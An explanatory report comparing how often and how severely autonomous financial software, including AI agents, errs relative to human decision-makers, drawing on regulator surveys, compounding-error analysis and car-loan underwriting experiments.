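# Reliability of Autonomous Financial Software Compared with Human Decision-Makers

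## What counts as an unreviewed financial decision and as an error

Autonomous financial software makes decisions about money and carries them out without waiting for a person. Banks use it to approve loans and stop suspicious card payments, investment firms use it to place trades, and government departments have used it to calculate debts and demand repayment. People used to do all of this work and still do much of it, so we can compare how often they and the software make mistakes, and how serious those mistakes are. The result depends heavily on what counts as an unreviewed decision and what counts as a mistake.

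In this report, an *unreviewed decision* is one that takes effect before any person has examined that particular case. A credit manager who writes a lending policy has not examined the applications later decided under it. Payments that an auditor samples at the end of the month are also unreviewed decisions, because they took effect before the auditor examined them.

### One payment and one loan

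Suppose a bakery owes its flour supplier £640. The owner reads the invoice, types the amount and account number into a banking app and confirms the payment. In a larger company, a clerk would enter the payment and a finance manager would release it. That arrangement has a *human in the loop*, meaning a person must approve each decision before it takes effect.

The bank then makes some decisions of its own. One program checks that the balance covers £640 and that the payment falls under the daily limit. Another compares the payment with the bakery's past behaviour and estimates the chance of fraud. If the estimate is low, the bank releases the money without an employee seeing the payment. If it is high, the bank holds the payment, and an analyst may phone the owner. The supplier's bank credits the supplier, and software settles what the two banks owe each other while operations staff watch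 for faults. These staff are *on the loop*, meaning that the software acts by itself but they can intervene.

A single payment therefore contains several decisions, which get very different amounts of human attention. The owner reviewed the decision to pay the supplier by tapping "confirm", but nobody reviewed the bank's decision to release the money. The first step can also happen without a person if the bakery sets up a standing order or lets an AI agent read and pay its invoices. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

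Now suppose the baker applies for a personal loan of £1,000. The lender's software fetches her credit record and checks a few fixed requirements, such as age and minimum income. A model then estimates the probability that she will default, or fail to repay. Suppose the software approves anyone below 6%, declines anyone above 9%, and sends the cases in between to an underwriter, the employee who decides on loans. No person decides the other cases. If the baker's application goes to the underwriter, he may phone her and learn that she missed a payment in March because a large customer paid her late. This explanation is *soft information*, meaning facts about a case that are missing from the fields a model reads.

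Another lender could have an underwriter sign every approval with the model's estimate on the screen. This nominally puts a human in the loop, but the signature doesn't show how much the underwriter checked. Or a manager could look at the approval rate once a week. She would notice if approvals doubled overnight, but she couldn't detect one bad loan.

After the payout, software collects the instalments and sends a reminder when one is missed. The supplier will complain within days if the £640 does not arrive, but a bad loan can look like a good one for most of its term.

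### Three kinds of software

*Fixed-rule software* follows instructions that someone wrote in advance and gives the same output for the same input. A simple example is a standing order that pays £640 into an account on the first of each month. If the result is wrong, the instruction was wrong, the program did not follow it, or a situation arose that the instruction's writer had not thought of.

A *statistical model* is a formula fitted to past cases that predicts an outcome, such as the baker's default probability. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the FCA, found that gradient boosting, one family of such models, made up 32% of the AI uses that firms reported. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Because a statistical model estimates probabilities,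 it will be wrong about some individuals even when it works as intended. Its estimates also depend on the future resembling the cases it was fitted to, so *changed conditions*, such as a recession after years of growth, can make them inaccurate even if nobody changes the code.

An *AI agent* is a language model that plans a task and uses tools to carry it out in several steps. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) gives the example of moving a customer's idle cash into a higher-yield account. To do that, an agent might read the balance, estimate upcoming bills, compare interest rates, open an account and transfer the money, and it could go wrong at any of these steps. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives*, a study of such systems in finance, emphasizes their ability to make and execute decisions "without ongoing human engagement". The instruction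 is usually in ordinary language, which is easier to misread than a standing order, and the same request may produce different steps each time.

Evidence about one of these does not apply to the others. For example, a good record for credit models is very little evidence that agents can pay invoices reliably. But firms combine them. In the loan example above, a statistical model estimated the probability and a fixed rule turned it into a yes or a no, so a bad approval could come from a poor estimate or a badly chosen 6% cutoff.

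### Types of error

An *execution error* is an action that differs from the intended one, such as the bank sending £6,400 instead of £640, or sending £640 twice. A *judgement error* is an action that was carried out as intended but was a poor decision given the information available, such as paying the flour invoice when the supplier's account number had changed the day before and nobody had asked why. A *systematic error* is one fault that produces the same mistake in every case it affects. It can be an execution error, such as a misplaced decimal point in the payment program, or a judgement error, such as a model that overrates everyone in one trade. Its repetition strongly affects the size of losses.

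Execution errors and judgement errors are harder to tell apart with agents, because the intended action isn't always clear. Say a customer asks an agent to put her spare cash wherever it earns most, and the agent locks all of it into a one-year account a week before the rent is due. If she had told it to keep £1,000 free, this is an execution error. If she had not, but her account history showed the rent going out every month, it is better described as a judgement error. If the agent had no access to anything that showed the rent, the fault probably lies in the instruction. FinRegLab lists poor instructions among the ways agents could damage a household's finances.

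Loans cause a different confusion. A default looks like a mistake, and often it is not one. Take a loan of £1,000 on which the borrower owes £1,100 after a year, and assume for simplicity that the lender loses the whole £1,000 if she defaults and has no other costs. With a default probability of 5%, the expected profit is

0.95 × £100 − 0.05 × £1,000 = £45.

Approving the loan is a sound decision from the lender's side. A lender that makes a thousand such loans should expect about 50 defaults and a profit of about £45,000. Those defaults are priced in, so a single default does not by itself show careless lending. A lender breaks even when 100(1 − *p*) = 1,000*p*, at a default probability *p* of about 9.1%, which is roughly where the lender above stops lending.

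A gap between the estimate and the results over many loans would be evidence of error. If borrowers default independently, chance would rarely produce many more than 65 defaults. With 80 defaults, the model very likely underestimated the risk of default, although the lender still made about £12 per loan. With 120, the lender lost about £32 per loan. Whether that loss reflects an error also depends on what the lender could have known when it approved the loans. If a large local employer closed without warning, the defaults were not independent, and 120 of them may reflect changed conditions more than bad judgement.

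A poor decision can also turn out well. A lender that knowingly approves someone with a 30% chance of default has made a poor decision on these terms, but in seven cases out of ten the borrower repays and nobody notices the error. Wrongly declined applicants are even harder to identify, because a loan the lender never made has no repayment record.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires software and people to decide the same cases. The lender above might report that loans approved by its software default at 3% and loans approved by its underwriters at 7%. That difference would reflect which applications each received, because the underwriters saw only applicants whose default risk the model had estimated at between 6% and 9%. They could be excellent at their job and still have a higher default rate than the software.

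It is harder to decide what information each should have. The underwriter who phoned the baker knew about the late-paying customer, while a model may use two years of bank transactions that no underwriter has time to read. A researcher who wants to know which judges better should give both the same file. A lender choosing between the two may reasonably test each as it would normally work, with phone calls and transaction data included, but the result will then partly reflect differences in information and cannot show which has better judgement.

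Software and people must also be judged by the same measure of harm. Imagine a clerk who makes fifty errors of £10 in a year and a program that makes only one, sending £64,000 instead of the £640 due. The program makes fewer errors, but it sends £63,360 in error, some of which the bakery may get back, while the clerk's errors total £500. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, remarks in *It's Still Not Magic* (2026) that "mostly right" may do for some financial tasks and be dangerous in others. It also matters whose harm is measured. Turning away a borrower who would have repaid costs the lender £100 of interest in the example above, and may cost the borrower much more.

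Finally, a comparison needs a count of all decisions as well as failures, which a lot of published material on AI agents lacks. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports the consultancy's survey of 1,754 senior leaders across business and government. About 99% of the organisations had experienced at least one agent issue or near miss in the past year that required someone to step in or put things right. The survey did not measure severity, and it counted wrong actions that a control blocked before they had any effect. An organisation whose agents fail once in ten actions would also give the same answer as one whose agents fail once in ten million. It would help to know how many of these organisations had a human mistake that needed correcting in the same year, which was presumably most of them.

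An error count includes only the errors that somebody noticed. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *An eye on AI in financial services*, quotes a warning from a global survey that errors become harder to detect as decision-making becomes more automated. A low recorded error rate can therefore mean that the software makes few errors or that nobody is checking for them. The obvious way to tell which is to check a random sample of all decisions.

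### How common unreviewed decisions are

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed British firms repeatedly, and their 2024 survey is the more useful one here because it counted uses of AI. Of the uses reported by the 118 firms that responded, 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the software could make a range of decisions alone, with human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, that is about 13% of all uses. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2%.

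The successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. The regulators received 196 responses, 105 of them to the full survey, which asked detailed questions about agents. The shares below are of those 105 firms, and they overlap because one firm can run several types of agent.

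| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The two figures of 2% cannot show whether anything has changed since 2024, because the earlier one is a share of uses and the later one is a share of firms (two of 105). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

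The 2% also seems too low as a measure of unreviewed decisions in the sense used here. An agent that executes an action within predefined rules, without anyone reviewing the case first, has made an unreviewed decision, and 46% of firms have agents that may do this. Much of that activity probably has little to do with moving money, since the most widely deployed agents are for office productivity and coding. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the largest trading firms, do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网.

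CIO Dive cites a report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. Different samples may explain part of the gap with the British 2%, but different definitions of "autonomy" probably explain more, because the British figure would rise sharply if it included agents acting within preset rules. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% of the institutions used agents in their operations and another 25% were running pilots, with varying degrees of human involvement.

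None of these percentages is a share of decisions. A bank may report a fraud model that decides on every customer card payment as one use of AI, and an assistant that drafts memos also counts as one use. Counting by firm gives a giant bank and a small broker the same weight, although the ten respondents with the most systems accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported in the 2026 British survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The surveys are also limited to AI, which the 2024 edition defined as the simulation of human intelligence by machines. That definition hardly fits a standing order or a balance check, so the figures largely omit the plain fixed-rule programs that probably make most of the unreviewed decisions in finance.

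## How frequency, repetition and delay determine losses

Software can make far fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still expose a firm to a bigger worst loss, because a systematic error continues until somebody finds it. A rough formula for a year's losses counts such errors separately from routine ones:

expected loss = (*N* × *p* × *L*) + (*q* × *M* × *K*)

The left-hand part covers routine errors, where *N* is the number of decisions, *p* the probability that a given decision is wrong, and *L* the average loss per error. The right-hand part covers a systematic fault, where *q* is the probability that such a fault occurs during the year, *M* the number of wrong decisions it causes before anyone notices, and *K* the loss on each. "Expected" means the average over many years like this one, and the loss in any single year may be far from it.

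### A million payments a year

This example uses invented figures. A firm makes 1,000,000 payments a year, and each error costs it £50. Its clerks get one payment in 1,000 wrong, which costs £50,000 a year. Software gets one in 100,000 wrong, which costs £500. But the software also has a 2% chance each year of a fault that makes every payment wrong until somebody finds it.

Suppose that takes one day. The firm makes about 2,740 payments a day, so the fault costs about £137,000. Multiplying that cost by 2% adds £2,740 to the software's expected loss, bringing it to £3,240. The clerks' expected loss is about fifteen times as large.

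The worst years look very different. If the clerks' errors are independent of each other, their number will rarely stray more than a few dozen from 1,000, and a year costing more than £55,000 is very unlikely. The software costs about £500 in 49 years out of 50 and more than £137,000 in the other one. The size of that loss depends almost entirely on how long the fault lasts:

| Time until someone finds the fault | Payments spoiled | Loss if the fault occurs | Software's expected loss per year |
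|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 114 | £5,700 | £614 |
| 1 day | 2,740 | £137,000 | £3,240 |
| 1 week | 19,200 | £959,000 | £19,700 |
| 18 days | 49,300 | £2.47 million | £49,800 |
| 30 days | 82,200 | £4.11 million | £82,700 |

The expected costs of clerks and software are equal if the fault lasts about 18 days. A firm that looked only at averages would then have no preference, although the software carries a one-in-fifty chance of losing about £2.5 million in a year. A large bank could absorb that loss, but a small company might not survive it and should be willing to pay more than the expected loss to avoid that risk.

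The 2% is the least certain number here, and it matters a lot if a fault could go undiscovered for weeks. If the firm is sure to find a fault within a day, the exact figure hardly matters, because *q* would have to reach about 36% before the software cost as much as the clerks. The firm can't confirm the 2% from its own experience. With a yearly risk of 2%, the chance of ten years without a fault is 82%, and it would take nearly 150 years without one to reject a 2% risk at the usual 5% level of statistical significance.

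The example also makes the clerks look too reliable by assuming they have no systematic faults. A wrong account number in a supplier list would misdirect every payment to that supplier, no matter who entered the payment. And many software faults affect only some payments. A fault that spoils one payment in a hundred does a hundredth of the daily damage of one that spoils them all, but it is probably harder to spot, and if it runs a hundred times as long, the total loss is the same.

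The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more decisions it can affect. The firm above makes about two payments a minute, while a trading program may send thousands of orders in that time, which is how the American broker Knight Capital could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour in 2012. Lending decisions are slower, but their errors take much longer to show. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 of the simplified £1,000 loans from the previous section each month, using a model that predicts 5% defaults when the true rate is 12%. Borrowers repay after a year, so no loan can default in the first year, and by the end of it the lender has made 12,000 loans. At an average loss of £32 per loan, it is on course to lose £384,000 before it sees the first default. Human checks can reduce *p* or *M*, but only to the extent that the checker catches the errors.

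### Errors that accumulate over steps

The payments example treats each decision as separate. An AI agent's task is a chain of steps, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. If every step succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, and one failure sinks the task, we get the chance of success by multiplying that probability by itself once for each step. For a task of 50 steps,

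0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 and 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures in a 50-step task from about 39 in 100 to about 5, though it changes the score on a single-step test by only 0.9 percentage points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation between step and task success to calculate the task length at which the chance of success falls to half. This length is ln 0.5 / ln *s*, where *s* is the success rate per step, which gives about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. For a 50-step task to succeed 99 times in 100, a firm could tolerate only about one error in 5,000 steps.

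They state that this relies on two simplifying assumptions, that accuracy is independent and constant from step to step and that the model never corrects itself. In their own experiment, accuracy did change. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total, a task similar to keeping an account balance. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

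To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Later answers got worse as that share rose. This suggests that a run that has gone wrong may keep adding mistakes, and so raise the loss per failure. It does not affect the chance of a flawless run, which contains no earlier errors. However, accuracy also fell over 100 turns when the history was entirely correct, which makes long flawless runs rarer than the formula predicts. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by their own past errors, and GPT-5 with reasoning switched on executed more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

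Agents are more likely to complete long tasks if they correct their own errors. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs 80% of these errors before they do harm, its effective error rate falls to 0.2%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to about 90%. Agents may not do this reliably, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This shows that agents can fail to correct an error even when the relevant information is available. However, the tasks were not financial, a language model did the annotation, and a sample of failures cannot show how often agents repair a mistake and go on to succeed.

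Repairs carry a risk when money has already left the account. Some agent systems recover by returning to a saved state, and Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary payment software guards against this by attaching a reference to each request so that the receiving system can detect a repeat. An agent may rewrite the request with different details, and if the reference no longer matches, the flour supplier receives £640 twice.

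Measured success rates on longer tasks can be higher or lower than the simple formula predicts, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the research, also reports. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 attempts by ten models, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula predicts 33%. The average for all ten models fell less than predicted, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to about 34%.

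One reason the formula can be inaccurate is that tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent had a success rate of 99.9% per step on half of its tasks and 97% on the other half, it would complete 86% of ten-step tasks. From that figure, the formula predicts that it would complete 48% of fifty-step tasks, but it would actually complete 58%. The agent would seem to become more reliable as tasks went on, even though its error rate within each task stayed constant.

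Comparisons with people are also difficult because human and AI success rates may fall differently as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted the agents tested by METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI can complete. People succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may have been better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the data may have pooled people of different ability, which would also make the success rate fall more slowly.

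In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the agents' failure rate probably falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of this kind cannot establish that, for the reason in the example above. Zhao looked instead at whether repeated attempts at the same task succeed or fail together. In the older of two METR data sets, this suggests that the risk of failure rises during a task for the five strongest models. In the newer one, the result disappears for tasks whose length METR measured by timing people instead of estimating it. All of this depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. The multiplication is a reasonable first guess, but a firm that wants to know how often an agent completes a 50-step task should run the whole task many times.

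### Firms that share a model

The same fault can also affect many firms at once. If ten lenders use unrelated credit models, each with a 2% yearly chance of a serious fault, there is an 18% chance that at least one lender has a fault in a given year, and practically no chance that all ten do. If they all use the same model, the chance of any fault drops to 2%, but a fault then affects all ten. The average number of affected lenders is 0.2 a year either way. Sharing software also makes a clean record weaker evidence of reliability. Fifteen years without a fault at ten firms with unrelated software amount to 150 years of evidence about faults of this kind, but to little more than fifteen if the firms share one program.

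When one lender wrongly tightens its criteria, its applicants can borrow elsewhere unless all the other lenders make the same mistake. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a similar scenario in which many firms rely on the same open-source model components or data, a hidden error leads them all to misprice credit, and the resulting losses make them cut lending to the wider economy. In financial markets, firms with similar models may hold similar positions and have to sell at the same time, which pushes prices down further and forces more sales.

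It is hard to say how close firms are to this. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) cites a Bank of England figure that the three largest outside providers supply 44% of the third-party AI models used by British financial firms, up from 18% in 2022. Supply has become more concentrated, but firms that share a provider may still use different models, and the figure excludes models that firms build themselves.

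A shared model can do harm even when it works as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyse two firms that take turns, in random order, to pick one candidate each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second often has to take the algorithm's second choice. An independent evaluator might have ranked a different person first, and under the theorem's conditions that person is better on average than a second choice. Within a certain range of accuracy, each firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both end up with worse candidates than if neither had adopted it.

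The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one example with three candidates, the total value of those chosen is about 4% lower, and in another standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. The setup also fits lending less well than hiring, because a lender can approve thousands of applicants. Simultaneous failure seems a more serious concern for finance.

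People also err together. Loan officers learn the same rules of thumb and earn bonuses for the same things. A fund manager who loses money alongside everyone else is less likely to be blamed than one who loses it alone. Depositors panic together. The Bank of England's precedent for collective mispricing is the 2008 crisis, which people and their much simpler models produced without modern AI. Kleinberg and Raghavan also extend their conclusion to any decision-makers whose evaluations are highly correlated.

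Some experimental evidence supports the reply. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a trading experiment with language models in place of the 32 finance professionals whom other researchers had tested. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see how others had traded. The professionals followed their private information 46–51% of the time, and the models 61–97%, depending on the version of the experiment. About 20% of the professionals' decisions were part of cascades, in which traders set aside their own information because of what others have done, compared with 0–9% of the models' decisions.

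These were older models, and the paper did not test what happens when many firms rely on the same model. In one less reassuring variation, the experimenters used red to hint that the asset was valuable and green to hint that it was not, and the models made very few rational choices. An odd label that misleads one copy of a model could well mislead every copy.

Identical software doesn't always act identically, however. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article for the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. Investors that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was sound, because each loss during training had taught them to avoid staying in. So firms can fail together without sharing a model if their systems learned the same lesson. Language-model investors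 never withdrew from a sound fund. When the outlook was middling, copies of the same model with the same instructions disagreed about what the others would do and made different choices.

Both experiments used simple artificial markets. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents follow one another more closely when a market is under stress, which is when people are most likely to do so.

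## Experiments that compare software and human loan underwriters

The best evidence on whether software or people make better lending decisions comes from an American car-loan company that randomly assigned each application to one or the other. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) analysed the company's records in *Rise of the Machines*. Most of the borrowers had weak credit. They paid about 19% annual interest, and more than a fifth defaulted.

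The company lends through car dealers. A dealer sends a buyer's application to several lenders, and the ones willing to make the loan bid for it. In 2013 the company launched software that could make the whole decision without an underwriter. Jansen and colleagues report that each application had a 50% chance of going to the software and otherwise went to a person. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to about 140,000 loans.

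The software was a fairly simple statistical model that used regression to weight risk factors such as credit score and income. The underwriters followed guidelines that sorted loans into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate, as Jansen and colleagues explain in their appendix. Two borrowers in the same tier could get the same rate even if one was clearly riskier. The experiment therefore compares two procedures, and better guidelines might have narrowed the gap between them. It also provides no evidence about AI agents.

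### Profit, defaults and price

The software's loans earned more and defaulted less, although they carried higher interest rates:

| Outcome | Underwriters | Difference for the software | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | +2.7 points | 10.2% higher |
| Loans that default | about 23.5% | −1.6 points | 6.8% lower |
| Yearly interest rate | about 18.7% | +0.44 points | 2.4% higher |

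Only about 19,000 of the loans had reached the end of their original term when the data stopped. For loans still running, Jansen and colleagues estimated future payments and defaults with a separate model trained on more than 15 years of the company's older loans. These estimates don't seem to explain the software's advantage, because it was 2.5 points on the 19,000 loans alone.

Some of the extra profit came from charging higher interest rates. On a $10,000 loan over 69 months, the average term, raising the rate from 18.7% to 19.1% adds about $2.50 to each monthly payment, or $173 if the borrower pays for the whole term. That is 1.7% of the loan, compared with a profit gap of 2.7 points. But many borrowers default or pay early, and later payments are worth less than money today. A borrower who pays off the loan after three years pays only about $110 extra. The higher rate could therefore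 explain roughly a third to a half of the gap.

Fewer defaults could explain most of the rest. Assuming each avoided default saves the lender 60% of what it invested, a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower would add about one percentage point of profit.

The underwriters' lower rates may not have been errors, since a lender might accept thinner margins to win more business. However, the two sides ended up with about the same number of loans, so there is no sign that the lower rates won the underwriters more of them. For borrowers, the software's higher rate just made loans more expensive. The fall in defaults may have spared some people a repossession, but part of it could have come from the software choosing different borrowers.

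The researchers also compared loans that had similar borrowers, cars and terms. In this comparison, the interest gap was smaller, at 0.29 points, and the default gap was larger, at 2.1 points, which suggests that the software was better at judging risk. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the software and the underwriters had chosen which borrowers to accept and on what terms.

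### Why the underwriters did worse

One explanation is that the underwriters' interests differed from the company's. For risky borrowers, the company restricted loans above 125% of the car's value ($12,500 on a $10,000 car). Above this limit, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more, which made the bid less competitive. In *Rise of the Machines*, a discussion of an earlier draft under the same title, Indarte (2021) notes that underwriters received an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay tied to their loans' performance. An underwriter could therefore gain by approving a loan to a risky borrower at 124.9% of the car's value.

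Jansen and colleagues found that human-approved loans bunched just below the limit of 125% of the car's value, and that past bankruptcies were unusually common among these borrowers. The underwriters should have charged them more, but they undercut the software by about 0.27 points more just below the limit than just above it. The researchers also looked for evidence that someone had inflated car values to get loans under the limit, and found none.

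The damage took more than a year to appear. One year after the loans began, the default gap between people and software was no wider just below the limit than among nearby loans, so a manager reviewing the loans then would have seen nothing wrong. The gap just below the limit was 4.3 points wider than among nearby loans after two years, and 8 points wider after three.

The software's profit advantage was about 7.5 points on loans just below the limit and 2.3 points on other loans close to it. Since a large gap remains where the limit gave no reason to bunch, bunching probably explains only a small part of the overall difference.

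The researchers' other explanation is that people struggle with complicated cases. The software's profit advantage, in percentage points, was largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high debt relative to income:

| Credit score | High debt-to-income | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.31 | 3.98 | 2.39 |
| Medium | 3.52 | 2.92 | 1.77 |
| High | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.64 |

The abstract describes software and human performance on simple, low-risk loans as similar, but in Jansen and colleagues' appendix, the software is still ahead by 2.64 points in the safest group.

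The researchers also measured each loan's complexity separately from its risk. They defined complexity as the expected error in predicting whether a loan would default, which they estimated by predicting defaults among the company's older loans and finding which kinds of loan produced large errors. The software's advantage was greater for more complex loans, even after the researchers controlled for the probability of default.

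This doesn't separate the two ideas as well as one might hope. If a model correctly gives a borrower a default probability of *p*, its average distance from the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is about 0.10 for a borrower with a 5% risk and 0.42 for one with a 30% risk. A risky loan therefore counts as complex even when the borrower's circumstances are simple. The adjustment for default probability should remove much of this overlap, but perhaps not all.

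Indarte suggests that complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. If so, the gap between underwriters and software on these loans may reflect incentives as much as limited ability. She proposes testing whether bunching is more common among complex loans, and whether underwriters beat the software at maximising their own pay. A lender could fix bad incentives by changing the pay scheme, without replacing its staff.

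### What happens to refused applicants

About 93% of the applications never became loans at this company. It refused some, lost others to rival bidders, and presumably lost a few because buyers changed their minds. Nobody can observe whether these applicants would have repaid. This missing-outcome problem affects every study of lending, and it makes a cautious lender look good. A lender that approves ten applicants out of a hundred may have no defaults while turning away dozens of people who would have repaid.

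Random assignment solves part of the problem because the applications sent to the software and to the underwriters should be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. A refused application earns the lender nothing, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. We could therefore compare the two sides fairly by their profit per application received, including refusals, without knowing anything more about the refused applicants.

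The 10.2% figure measures profit per dollar invested in loans, so it is not quite that comparison. Suppose the underwriters and the software each receive 1,000 applications for $10,000 loans. If the underwriters make 70 loans at a 26% profit and the software makes 50 at 29%, the underwriters earn $182,000 and the software earns only $145,000, even though its loans are more profitable per dollar. In the experiment, the two made about the same number of loans, so this is unlikely to reverse the result. Jansen and colleagues mention that the company sent more loans to the software near the end as its confidence in the software grew, but they compare loans made in the same month, which should correct for most of this change.

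Indarte points out that the ideal data for checking the random assignment would include the characteristics of rejected applicants, which would show whether the software and the human underwriters received similar people. She suggests looking at application dates instead, since a date should not affect an underwriter's decision. The later appendix adjusts for the day of the week and the day of the month, among other things, and the software's profit advantage stays at 2.4 points. This gives some support to the random assignment, but it covers only the applications that became loans.

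Random assignment cannot tell us how many good borrowers each side refused. The most direct way to find out is to lend to a random sample of people whom the lender would normally turn away. With the simplified £1,000 loans from the first section, and a default rate of 20% among these people, each loan would lose £120 on average:

0.80 × £100 − 0.20 × £1,000 = −£120.

A hundred of them would cost about £12,000. A large lender could easily afford this, and it would learn whether its refusals were sound.

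The missing outcomes also affect the software, because a lender fits its model to loans approved in the past. For example, underwriters may have approved applicants with low scores only when they had a convincing explanation for a missed payment. If those borrowers repaid well, the model will underestimate the risk of a low score and approve applicants who have the same score but no such explanation. The repayment data reflect the underwriters' soft information, which the model doesn't have, so its predictions may get worse once underwriters no longer screen applicants.

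### Lending after the start of COVID-19

The experiment's data end in July 2019, so they don't cover a recession. In the working paper *When Models Fail* (September 2025), Khoei examines what happened to automated car lending when the pandemic began. Khoei looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of software jumped, because no lender in this study randomly assigned applications.

At two lenders, the share of loans approved by software jumped at certain FICO scores (the standard American credit scores). At Nissan's finance company, the share was 16 percentage points higher just above a score of 720 than just below it. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 percentage points at 660 and by 24 at 700. A borrower with a score of 721 is much like one with a score of 719, but is more likely to get a decision from software. If borrowers just above a threshold default more often than their slightly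 higher scores would suggest, software may be the reason.

The method divides the jump in defaults by the jump in automation. If crossing a threshold raised automation by 10 points and defaults by 0.5 points, the estimated effect of automation would be 5 points. Khoei then compared the effect on loans made before and after the pandemic began, using 179,968 loans for new cars from 2018 to 2022. Positive numbers mean more defaults on automated loans:

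| Default within | Gap before the pandemic | Change in the gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 points | +3.6 points |
| 24 months | 0.5 points | +9.1 points |
| 36 months | 1.6 points | +14.3 points |

None of the earlier gaps is statistically distinguishable from zero. The changes at 24 and 36 months are significant at the 5% level, and the change at 12 months is significant only at the 10% level.

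Khoei attributes the lack of a gap in stable times to the borrowers' fairly high credit scores, since the software in the earlier experiment had its largest advantage with borrowers who had low scores. That may be right, but the estimate is also very imprecise. At 36 months, the data are compatible with a gap of more than 10 points in either direction, so the method could not have detected a difference as small as the 1.6 points that Jansen and colleagues found. The result therefore does not show that people and software performed equally well.

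The estimate that automated loans defaulted 14.3 percentage points more often than human-approved loans is hard to take literally. Software approved about a third of the loans in this sample, and only 2.7% of all the loans defaulted within 36 months. A gap that large across the whole sample would have made the overall default rate at least 4.8%, even if no human-approved loan had defaulted. The estimate applies only to borrowers for whom the threshold determined whether software or a human made the decision, and they could be unusual. But the same method also implies that automated loans were larger relative to the car's value by 57 percentage points, or about $17,000 of extra debt on a $30,000 car.

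A general fall in defaults might have produced much of this result. Before the pandemic, 4.8% of borrowers just below the thresholds defaulted within 36 months, compared with 3.5% of those just above. The averages in Khoei's tables imply a rate of about 1% on later loans. If defaults fell by three quarters on both sides, the gap would shrink from 1.3 points to about 0.3, even if the software had become no worse. The 14.3-point estimate corresponds to a smaller change at the thresholds, about 0.8 points. Khoei adjusts for credit scores, but the published equation uses the same adjustment before and after the pandemic, so it may not remove this effect.

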